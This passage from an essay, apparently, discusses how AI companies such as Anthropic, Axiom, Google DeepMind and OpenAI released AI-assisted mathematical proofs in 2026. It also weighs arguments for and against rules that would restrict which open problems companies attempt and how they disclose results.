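Anthropic does not appear to have published general rules for releasing mathematics, but it has sometimes come close to following AGMAI's advice. In August an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), two of the company's mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a concise note for experts, Claude produced a Lean version, and two outside specialists examined the paper at short notice. One of the specialists was Dan Goldston, whose 2005 method underlies all the bounds on prime gaps.

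So at least two people at Anthropic understood the result, and independent experts saw it before the public did. But the company had used a famous problem to test a model that other scientists had no access to, which AGMAI later asked companies not to do.

Axiom's paper on the bound of 212 meets many of the release standards. It mainly omits the coefficients and an account of any other problems the company tried. Google DeepMind eventually put AlphaProof's methods through peer review, but the long wait shows how much more slowly journals publish results than companies announce them.

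### The case against restrictions

Rules against attempting a problem work only if nearly everyone follows them. AI systems largely developed at least four of the proofs from that week, those of OpenAI, Hanxin Zhang, Kintali and Sharifi. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four independently had a 90% chance of respecting a ban. The chance that all four would respect it is only about 66%, and a single group that ignores the ban can solve the problem before those who respect it.

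It is also unclear whom a rule for companies would bind. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis proof as the work of an Anthropic mathematician who used the company's tool. A rule that covered only official projects would let employees continue on their own, while mathematicians who took industry jobs would lose the freedom to choose their problems if the rule covered every employee.

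True results can help people who had no part in the race. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis established an error of roughly $x^{7/8}$ in the count of primes up to $x$, and four other papers in the same release already cite it. Another paper settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other papers in the release, so a delay in understanding one result can hold up several. Such delays are a reason to demand better papers, but only a weak argument against looking for the proofs.

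Little depends on the exact bound for prime gaps, so a delay of a year or two would have done other researchers little harm and could have given Stadlmann time to develop her method. A restriction makes most sense for problems like this, where the work matters more than the answer, though people often learn only afterwards which answers matter.

The last objection is that rules could limit people's freedom to choose what they work on. Nobody owns an open problem in mathematics, and the custom of not competing with a colleague's student has always been voluntary. This openness let outsiders such as Yitang Zhang and the amateur Liam Price solve problems that specialists had not. A list of forbidden problems could shut out people like Price as well as the companies, unless it applied only to large organizations. Alper and colleagues also count researchers' freedom to shape their own work among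 the values of mathematics, and they fear that companies will erode it. Rules on disclosure and notice avoid this conflict because they let everyone work on any problem and restrict only what a company does once it has an answer.
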